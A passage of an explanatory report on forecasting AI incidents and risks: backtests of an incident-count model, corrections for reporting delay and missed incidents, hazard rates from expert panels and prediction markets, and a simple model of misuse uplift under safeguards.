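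The medians are 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, with a 90% interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500. The medians grow by about 45% every year.

### How well it did

The team tested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time using only incidents from earlier years. They compared it with a simple rule that multiplies the average of the last three years by recent average growth.

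| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | About 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the simple rule. But the simple rule was closer in two of the three years, and the model's lower average error comes entirely from 2024. All three of the model's forecasts were too low.

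The test was probably also easier than real forecasting because the team seems to have used the 2025 version of the database throughout. A forecaster at the start of 2023 would have seen fewer incidents for 2022, since editors had not yet found the rest.

The forecast for 2025 was also too low. Its median of 302 is 17% below the 362 the AI Index later reported, and 25% below 403. Part of the gap comes from the team's data, which included 215 incidents for 2024 compared with the AI Index's 233, perhaps because some incidents lacked the labels the team needed. If the data left out the same share of incidents in 2025, the forecast corresponds to about 327 on the AI Index's basis, which is still too low. The team also had much of the year's data when it made this forecast. Applying the previous year's 44% growth to the 2024 total of 215 would have given a slightly closer forecast, 310, without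 any 2025 data.

The model's 90% intervals have not been tested independently. The team adjusted a setting for uncertainty about growth until the intervals contained the recorded totals for 2022 to 2024. At 0.60, the 2023 interval missed the recorded total. At 0.686, all three intervals contained the totals, and the team described the model as well calibrated on that basis. But they chose the setting to get this result, so it cannot confirm that the setting is right. Even with new data, three successes would be weak evidence, because intervals that contain only 70% of outcomes in the long run would still contain three in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

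The interval for 2030 is also suspiciously narrow. Uncertainty about growth should compound over five years, but the interval is only about 0.66 times as wide as its median, while the one-year intervals in the backtest had an average width of 1.68 relative to the forecasts. Starting from 302, the 2030 interval implies average growth of 33% to 53% a year. That leaves almost no room for the count to level off, which the team expects once AI adoption is complete.

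The team's headline claim was that incidents could increase 6 to 11 times by 2030. They divided the 2030 range by 215, which they described as the 2025 figure, but 215 is the 2024 total in their own table. Dividing by their 2025 median of 302 gives an increase of about 4 to 8 times, and dividing by the 362 incidents later recorded for that year gives about 3.5 to 7. Refitting the model with the higher 2025 figure would probably raise the 2030 forecast too. At 45% annual growth, 362 incidents in 2025 would become about 2,280 in 2030, still within the forecast range.

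The forecast was less accurate for the split among types of risk than for the total. The model's median for misuse by malicious actors fell from 83 incidents in 2024 to 76 in 2025, and its share of all incidents fell from 39% to 25%. But MIT found in the same database that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused intentionally. Blending in equal shares for each type may explain the error, because it lowers the share of the largest type and raises the shares of the smallest.

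It is too early to score the projection of 438 incidents for 2026. Editors added 467 incidents to the database between February and mid-November. If 63% of them happened in 2026, as in the May to July batch, the database held roughly 300 incidents from 2026 by then. Incidents from the rest of the year and late additions will raise that count.

### From reported counts to the underlying rate

Even a perfect forecast of the database's total would not reveal whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. The count is the product of three quantities:

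reported count = exposure × underlying rate × chance of recording

*Exposure* is the amount of AI use in which an incident could occur, measured in queries, users or hours of work by AI agents. The *underlying rate* here is the number of incidents per unit of use. The last term covers the steps by which an incident enters the database. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI and report it publicly, and then an editor has to find the report.

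With invented numbers, the three can easily move in different directions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 billion uses | 30 billion uses |
| Underlying rate | 2 per 10 million uses | 1 per 10 million uses |
| Actual incidents | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of recording | 5% | 8% |
| Reported count | 100 | 240 |

The reported count rises by 140% and actual incidents rise by 50%, even though harm per use of AI falls by half. A hospital or police force that deals with the victims therefore has more work.

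Recorded incidents rose from 233 to 362, or about 55%, which is consistent with many combinations of changes in AI use, incidents per use and the chance that an incident is recorded. If AI use doubled and the chance of recording stayed the same, incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only 30%, with the same chance of recording, incidents per use rose by about 20%. A better curve fitted to the counts wouldn't show which of these happened, because the counts contain no information about use.

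Each type of incident needs its own unit of exposure. Robotaxi crashes can be divided by miles driven, and harmful chatbot conversations by all conversations, if the companies release the figures. Fraud is harder to measure because a scammer who clones a voice may need only a few minutes with an AI tool to call hundreds of people. The number of calls therefore matters more than the number of uses. This difficulty is important because systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the incidents in MIT's data. Dividing all incidents by all AI queries would mostly compare fraud with unrelated uses, such as homework and office emails.

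News coverage is an easier denominator to obtain. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. This is only weak evidence against reading the rising count as a rising rate of harm, because AI news includes product launches and company earnings, so the share can fall when investors become more interested in AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others decline or come and go. A theme's share can change because journalists have turned to other topics, even if the harm has not changed.

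Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask a defined group of people the same question each year. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey relies on managers to notice and admit to incidents, rather than on journalists or database editors. It also leaves out most harm to the public, such as money lost to deepfake scams.

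The chance that an incident is recorded can change for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the hackathon team, one person compiled half of the database's reports, so that person's workload affects the count. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget, rising hosting costs and a search for sponsors. If the money ran out, the number of reported incidents would fall. New reporting laws could raise the count by revealing events that companies would otherwise have kept private.

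### Correcting for reporting delay

Incident counts for the most recent months are usually too low at first. In the batch that editors added from May to July 2026, 28 incidents happened in May, 13 in June and 15 in July. Part of the drop after May is due to the Kosovo search, which produced eight of the May incidents, but June and July had also had less time to accumulate reports. Atherton mentions several notable late-July cases involving AI agents that missed the cutoff and went into the next roundup.

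Epidemiologists face the same problem when laboratories report infections late, and they correct for it with *nowcasting*, which estimates how many recent events will eventually appear in the record. They first use older events to find the fraction F(d) that enters the record within a delay d. They then divide the current count by that fraction:

estimated final count = count so far / F(d)

Suppose editors typically add 40% of a month's incidents within three months. If they have added 30 incidents from a given month by then, the estimated total is 30 / 0.4 = 75. Dividing by 0.4 magnifies chance variation, so an error of 5 in the early count becomes an error of 12.5 in the estimate. Nowcasts for the last few weeks are therefore very uncertain.

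An analyst needs to know both when each AI incident happened and when it entered the database. The hackathon team proposed working out the entry dates from weekly copies of the database, which go back to March 2021. For its own 2025 figure, the team scaled up the partial year but did not properly account for late entries, which it acknowledged would make the figure too low.

The main difficulty is that the delays vary over time. From February to April 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites and added Croatian scam videos from 2023 and 2024. Treating these as ordinary late entries will make the estimates for recent months too high unless editors make similar searches in future, and leaving them out will make the estimates too low if they do. Recording why each incident was added, such as a new submission or a search of old news, would let analysts model the two separately.

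Incident dates can also be unreliable. Two incidents in the May to July batch, one of them a deepfake cryptocurrency scam, are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder. Taken literally, that date would give each incident a delay of more than six years.

The right correction also depends on the question. To forecast the 2026 total as it will appear on 1 February 2027, the analyst should estimate how many incidents editors will have added by that day, excluding any they find later. Estimating how many incidents actually happened takes more than nowcasting, because some will never enter the database.

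### Estimating missed incidents from two lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of missing events from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

For two incident databases with n₁ and n₂ entries, m of which appear in both, the estimated total is

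N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 900, and 180 appear in both. The second contains 60% of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 60% of all incidents, the total would be 900 / 0.6 = 1,500. The two databases together contain 1,020 different incidents, so about 480 would be in neither.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being in one does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor clearly violate this assumption, because both rely heavily on the news and are likely to include the same famous cases. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

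The error can be large. Suppose there are 500 prominent incidents and 4,500 obscure ones. The first database includes 60% of the prominent incidents and 2% of the obscure ones, while the second includes 80% and 10%. Even if inclusion in one database is independent of inclusion in the other within each group, the databases will have 390 and 850 incidents, with 249 in both. The formula then gives an estimate of about 1,330 incidents instead of the true 5,000.

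Analysts can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each group. In this example, that gives the correct numbers, 500 and 4,500. But the estimate for obscure incidents depends on an overlap of only nine cases. If the overlap had by chance been six, the estimate would have been 6,750. Analysts also have to sort incidents by prominence without judging prominence by whether a database includes them. With three or more lists, they can instead model some of the dependence between the lists, but they still can't count incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list.

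The databases would also need to cover the same period and define incidents the same way. If one counts job cuts and the other doesn't, analysts can't use the missing job cuts to judge how thorough the second database is. Analysts also have to recognize when two entries describe the same event, which is difficult when one database treats a fraud campaign as a single incident and another lists each victim. In the example with 300 and 900 incidents, missing a tenth of the true matches would reduce the overlap from 180 to 162 and raise the estimate from 1,500 to about 1,670. Shared reliance on the news pushes the estimate down, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

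The MIT tracker can't serve as the second list, since all its incidents come from the first. A source that doesn't depend on the news would be better, such as court records, hospital reports or insurance claims. False legal citations may be the most promising place to start, because judges write orders about them even when the press doesn't cover them. An analyst could search one year of orders from a fixed set of courts, match them by case name to the AI Incident Database, and estimate how many cases both sources missed. The estimate would apply only to false citations that someone caught in those courts.

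Matching other kinds of incident would be easier if databases shared a common identifier, which McGregor and colleagues planned in 2022. They also wanted databases in different countries and companies to exchange records. For capture–recapture, each database would have to note which incidents it had found before the exchange, because copied entries would increase the overlap and make the record look more complete than it is.

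## Estimating the chance of severe events

Forecasters can use hundreds of past cases to predict incident totals, but they may have none for the worst events. They then have to reason from the absence of disasters so far, the sizes of smaller losses, or what informed people believe.

### What a record of zero events shows

Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, statisticians look for the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. They solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and when n is large the answer is close to

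p ≈ 3/n

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If delivery drones under AI control complete 3,000 flights without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, since the rule gives only a ceiling.

For disasters, the trials are usually years, and the record covers very few. If four years pass without some kind of AI disaster, the ceiling on its rate is 3/4 of an event per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in any given year is 53%. A real record can be even shorter. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users, in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question resolved No after 19 months. On its own, that record can't rule out a rate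 of nearly two such disasters a year, so the forecasters' 0.5% estimate must have come from other knowledge about cyberattacks.

A Bayesian estimate includes such knowledge explicitly. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible rates, and updates it with the record. A common choice is the *gamma distribution*, which has two parameters, a and b. A gamma prior carries about as much weight as having already watched for b years and seen a events. After k events in T further years, the expected rate is

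(a + k) / (b + T)

Suppose a pessimist starts with a prior equivalent to having seen one event in 10 years, and an optimist with one equivalent to one event in 100 years. After four years without an event, the pessimist's estimate falls from 10% a year to 1/14, or 7.1%, and the optimist's falls from 1% to 1/104, or 0.96%. The estimates still differ by a factor of about seven, down from ten, so both mostly reflect the priors.

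Both methods also assume a steady rate, which is a bad assumption when AI use is growing quickly. Suppose the use of AI agents doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 8 in the fourth. If no event occurs in those four years, which total 15 units of use, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.2 events per unit. The fifth year adds 16 units, so its ceiling is 3.2 expected events, or a 96% chance of at least one. An analyst who counted years and ignored use would put that ceiling at 53%.

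Measuring exposure doesn't account for changes in capability. If no model could plan an attack on a power grid in 2023, the absence of such attacks that year can't be used to estimate how often more capable models will carry them out. Better safeguards could also mean that the old record overstates the risk. An analyst could give older years less weight, but this quickly reduces the amount of evidence. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, four years without a severe event provide less evidence than two years at full weight.

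### Heavy-tailed losses

The size of a disaster is as hard to estimate as its frequency. Adult heights cluster around a typical value, and nobody is ten times taller than average. Disaster losses often have a *heavy tail*, which means that enormous values are rare but still common enough to matter. A standard model for them is the *Pareto distribution*, under which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

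P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest loss in the data and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, losses above $10 billion are a tenth as common as losses above $1 billion. At that value or below, the distribution has no finite average. An analyst who keeps collecting losses will find that the average keeps jumping upward whenever a new giant arrives.

The largest past loss is a poor guide to how large future losses could be. After 100 incidents, if nothing about the incidents changes, there is a 50% chance that the next 100 will include one larger than any so far. With a heavy tail, the new record can be much larger than the old one; if α is 1, half of all new records are more than twice the old record, and a tenth are more than ten times as large. Under the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the largest of 100 losses is typically about five times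 the average, and a typical new record exceeds it by only about 13%. Preparing for the worst case on record plus a margin would therefore work well with a thin tail but badly with a heavy one.

A heavy tail can dominate a forecast's expected value, as a small prediction market shows. In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* put 64% on the lowest range, under 100 deaths or $100 million, and only 5% on the highest, at least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. The market's expected value was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. About 98% of that comes from the highest range, using midpoints for the lower ranges. The market had only three traders, so its numbers mean little, but the average of any forecast with this shape depends almost entirely on the outcomes forecasters know least about.

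### The panel's forecast as a yearly rate

In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Assuming such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

Multiplying the experts' 62% by these fractions gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. To compare periods of different lengths, analysts convert such numbers to a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of an event within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), so

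h = −ln(1 − chance) / t

| Period from mid-2026 | Chance of an event | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2031 | 16% | 3.1% a year |
| To the end of 2035 | 31% | 3.9% a year |
| To the end of 2050 | 62% | 3.9% a year |

If "by 2031" means before 2031 begins, the top figure rises to 3.7%. The experts' forecasts are therefore close to a constant 4% a year. Over the whole period, the superforecasters' median of 70% corresponds to about 5% a year, and the public's 35% to just under 2% a year.

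A constant hazard rate is more pessimistic than it looks. Suppose an expert thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 8% or 1% a year. The expert's overall estimate starts at 4.5%, but twenty years without an event would make 8% much less plausible and lower the estimate to 2.4%. Forecasters who are unsure of the rate and still expect about 4% a year in the 2040s probably think the danger will grow. But if AI use multiplies over those decades, 4% a year would mean much less risk per use than it does today.

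These calculations are approximate because the product of two medians is generally not the median of the products. For example, three experts might give overall chances of 90%, 62% and 30%. If they put the chance that the event happens in 2031, given that it happens at all, at 50%, 10% and 25%, the products are 45%, 6.2% and 7.5%, with a median of 7.5%. If they instead answer 25%, 50% and 10%, the products are 22.5%, 31% and 3%, with a median of 22.5%. Multiplying the medians, 62% and 25%, gives 15.5% in both cases.

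The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's earlier forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and the other half from individual experts' own uncertainty.

The panel most often expected a severe event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI. Insurers and regulators have long records of non-AI failures in infrastructure and transport, which could help estimate the size of a loss even where there is no record of AI causing one.

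### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

The institute asked for separate forecasts, under slow and rapid AI progress to 2030, of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
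|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the hazard rate is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. Panel members on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one of this size occurred.

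The median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute calculated AI's share of this risk for each respondent and then took the median, which avoids the problem with multiplying medians. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Earlier, in October 2024, the median forecast of 368 Metaculus users was a 35% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure (Tamay, *Ragnarök Question Series*). That question is narrower, because AI could play a part in a war or a pandemic without an AI failure. Some panel members who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it.

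Combining the two scenarios into one overall forecast requires a probability for each. The panel had earlier produced a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario, and 23% was their average answer. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, pointed out that this is not a plain probability. It could mean a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, or near certainty that 23% of the panel will. The institute changed its report's wording in response.

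### The MIT survey's higher numbers

The 272 experts in the MIT AI Risk Repository survey were much more worried about the next few years (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They first rated 24 risks in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in two further rounds, after seeing the group's answers and anonymous reasons. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, their mean probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 risks. The table shows the five with the highest average severity. The last column assumes pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

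| Risk | No added safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

A reader might want to add these up into a chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

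1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance and they were completely dependent, so that all of them happened or none did, the chance of at least one would be 10%. With the actual figures, it would be at least 21.5%, which is the chance of the most likely catastrophe. The chance implied by the experts' beliefs is probably well inside this range. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is very fast, and that each risk has a 30% chance if it is and a 1.4% chance if it isn't. Each risk still has an overall chance of 10%, but the chance of at least one is about 46%.

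Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Some risks also overlap by definition. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, that could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so treating the two risks as independent would count one disaster twice.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile, even without adding any probabilities together. The panel's forecasts imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The MIT experts gave a 21% chance by late 2030 to an event involving weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

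Differences in definition explain part of the gap. The panel forecast an event, while the MIT experts forecast harm that could build up gradually over five years. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. A risk that causes $20 billion in damage a year would still reach the new threshold in five years without any single disaster. The survey also counts intangible harms, such as a collapse of democracy, even if nobody dies.

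The question format could also have raised the estimates. When people divide points among five boxes, many feel that every box should get some, and an even split would put 20% on catastrophe. Severe financial loss stopped at $10 billion and catastrophic loss began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose one or the other. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can raise. If 80 experts say 2% and 20 say 45%, the median is 2% but the mean is 10.6%. They found that experts differed sharply over how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. Rankings also changed with the question format. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

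The remaining explanation is how the experts were selected. Some participants nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in their own field, which may be the ones they worry about most. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts specialise in AI risk and have no forecasting record. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. However, the superforecasters on the institute's panel gave a higher chance of a severe event than its experts did, so experts don't always give the higher estimates. The definitions probably matter most, because the MIT experts could count slow and intangible harms that the panel's question leaves out.

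Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard for a 10% forecast, since anything from 1% to 100% would meet it.

### Platform forecasts and their dates

Forecasts on question platforms change as news arrives and deadlines approach, so each one needs the date it was recorded. The table shows two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions before 2032 and three deadlines from the Manifold market on an AI incident with $1 billion in losses.

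| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 100 deaths or $1 billion | 75% (January 2025) | 80% (autumn 2025) |
| Metaculus, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 25% (December 2024) | 40% (autumn 2025) |
| Manifold, by the end of 2025 | 15% (12 July 2025) | 8% (30 October 2025) |
| Manifold, by the end of 2026 | 34% (12 July 2025) | 25% (30 October 2025) |
| Manifold, by the end of 2030 | 71% (12 July 2025) | 71% (30 October 2025) |

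A forecast can fall without traders becoming less worried. With a constant hazard rate and no event, the passage of time alone would have reduced the 2025 figure from 15% in July to about 6% in late October, when that option was still open. The actual figure was 8%, which suggests that traders had become slightly more worried. The unchanged figure for 2030 shows that they expected the event somewhat later but had not changed their view of the decade.

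The October prices on Manifold imply a hazard rate of about 23% a year from 2026 to 2030, nearly six times the panel's rate. Much of the difference must come from the market's dollar threshold, which is a hundred times lower than the panel's. But the market also had a stricter rule about AI's role, and without it the gap might have been larger.

The two Metaculus questions roughly indicate how heavy a tail forecasters expect. Using the same logarithm as before, 80% corresponds to 1.6 expected events and 40% to 0.5. Forecasters expected events above the higher threshold about a third as often, although it requires ten times as many deaths or 200 times as much damage. In the Pareto model, this gives an α of about 0.5 for deaths and 0.2 for money, and both values imply a tail so heavy that the average loss would be infinite. Some of this heaviness probably comes from inconsistency between the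 two groups of forecasters, since only 36 people had answered the question with the higher threshold by late 2024.

Other markets show how much the definition matters. In Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035*, which counts deaths from the use or misuse of AI, including suicides, the price was 73% in February 2026, based on six traders. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance of an incident that year with more than $100 million in damage. Both markets' criteria are easier to meet than the panel's, because the first lets deaths accumulate over the years instead of requiring them within a set window, and the second has a damage threshold a thousand times lower.

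### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose two forecasters put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.3% and 1.5%, figures taken from a study of AI and biological risk. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the true chance is 1.5%, how long will it take to find out?

Every question-year, meaning one question watched for one year, changes the odds between the two forecasts. A disaster multiplies the odds in favour of 1.5% by 5, because 1.5% is five times 0.3%. A year without a disaster multiplies them by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988, which is a tiny shift the other way. Taking logarithms, the average gain per question-year is

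0.015 × ln(0.015/0.003) + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.997) ≈ 0.0122

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3.0. Dividing by 0.0122 gives about 245 independent question-years, but this is only an average. An average of 3.7 disasters would occur in that many question-years, and the odds exceed 20 to 1 only if there are at least four, which happens about half the time. If the true rate is 0.3% instead, about 413 question-years are needed to favour that figure equally strongly.

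Forecasters can't easily get round this by asking more questions at once. Fifty questions over five years would supply 250 question-years only if the answers were independent, and one advance in AI could make many of the disasters more likely together. A single resolved question provides almost no evidence about which forecast was better. When the infrastructure question resolved No, the result favoured a forecast of 0.5% over one of 5% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

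*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Without feedback, forecasters can't learn whether their 1% estimate should have been 0.1%.

### Eliciting low probabilities

People also have trouble settling on a small probability. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published its members' estimates of the chance that AI would cause a million deaths. One member reported wavering between 0.2% and 20% and considered taking the geometric mean of several attempts. The geometric mean of those two numbers is 2%, while the ordinary average is 10.1%, so the choice of average changes the forecast by a factor of about five.

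Another member broke the problem into parts, giving a 40% chance that artificial superintelligence would arrive within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it did, and a 20% chance if it did not. Together these give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. The estimate includes wars in which armies use AI. Breaking a forecast down helps others see where they disagree, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable, and the 70% is at least as hard to check as the final answer.

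Mistaken forecasts distort the mean more when the true probability is close to zero. If 99 people say 0.3% and one misreads the question and says 50%, the mean rises to 0.8%, more than double what nearly everyone believes. Using the median prevents this, but it also means ignoring anyone who has a good reason to say 50%.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute named better ways of eliciting low probabilities as a research aim. One suggestion is to have people answer in the form "1 in x", since 1 in 67 and 1 in 333 may be easier to tell apart than 1.5% and 0.3%. Another is to have them compare the event with events of known frequency. Such methods could make answers more consistent, but with so few disasters, it is hard to show that they make answers more accurate. Researchers could test them on rare events with long records, such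 as large earthquakes, but would then have to assume that the benefit carries over to AI.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

If people who forecast the near future well also agreed about distant risks, that would be a reason to trust them. The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a test of whether they agree. Hadshar and the institute report that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part from June to October, forecasting and discussing a range of risks in four stages.

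By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The results for the most accurate quarter of participants therefore don't clearly support either the worried or the unworried side.

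This is only weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, which would make any link hard to detect. The questions were also an odd test of skill, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

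On AI itself, the groups did differ. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

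Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast AI improved after 2022, so the evidence is closer to that from a single question. The evidence also concerns capability, and someone can be right about how quickly AI improves but wrong about how much harm follows. The results still bear on risk indirectly, since the institute's later panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely if progress is rapid.

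The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

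## Forecasting misuse from what models can do

When forecasters have no past attacks to extrapolate from, they can build an estimate from its parts: how many people would try to cause harm, how often they would try and how often they would succeed. They then ask how an AI system changes each number. Developers already test what their models can do, and forecasters can use this method to turn the test results into estimates of risk.

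### The chain from attackers to harm

In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

AI can affect all four factors, but most directly the chance of success. Suppose attackers succeed with probability p₀ without AI and p₁ with unrestricted AI, and that safeguards stop a share s of them from getting useful help. The average chance of success is then

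p₀ + (1 − s)(p₁ − p₀)

In an invented example, 1,000 criminals each attempt two computer frauds a year. They succeed 1% of the time without AI and 3% with it, and each success costs the victims $5 million.

| | Chance of success | Successes a year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 20 | $100 million |
| AI without safeguards | 3% | 60 | $300 million |
| AI with safeguards that stop three-quarters of attackers from getting help | 1.5% | 30 | $150 million |
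| The same safeguards, but AI attracts 500 more attackers | 1.5% | 45 | $225 million |

Many safeguards slow attackers down without stopping them completely, so *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the chance of success depend on how long an attacker spends. If getting around the safeguards takes more time than the AI assistant saves, the assistant gives no *uplift*, meaning it doesn't increase risk compared with having no assistant. The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so it leaves out the newcomers in the table's last row.

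Most attacks have several steps that must all work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Sceptics often use this to argue that help with one step has a limited effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to a biological attack. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information and a 2% chance of completing the other steps, perfect information would only raise the overall chance from 1% to 2%. The argument is weaker if an AI system helps with every step. If AI makes success at each of five steps a fifth more likely, the overall chance is multiplied by about 2.5 (1.2⁵).

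### Which factor dominates the uncertainty

Forecasters can be wrong about every factor, but the errors partly cancel out. Suppose each estimate has a 90% range that runs from the central value divided by f to the central value multiplied by f. If the errors are independent and each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the product has a range of the same form, with a factor F given by

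(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²

The table applies this to the example with safeguards and no extra attackers.

| Factor | Central value | 90% range | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 60% |
| Attempts per attacker | 2 | 1 to 4 | 5% |
| Chance of success | 1.5% | 0.75% to 3% | 5% |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $1 million to $25 million | 29% |

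F is about 20, so the forecast of $150 million has a 90% range of roughly $8 million to $2.9 billion. If a developer's tests established the chance of success exactly, F would fall only to about 18. If police intelligence narrowed the number of attackers to within a factor of two, F would fall to about 7. In this example, the chance of success, which is the input that model tests measure best, contributes little to the uncertainty.

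Tests are more useful for comparing two situations. If AI changes only the chance of success, the other factors cancel, and harm with a safeguarded AI is 1.5 times the harm without AI, whether there are 100 attackers or 10,000. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident about how much a model multiplies a risk even if they have little idea how large the risk is.

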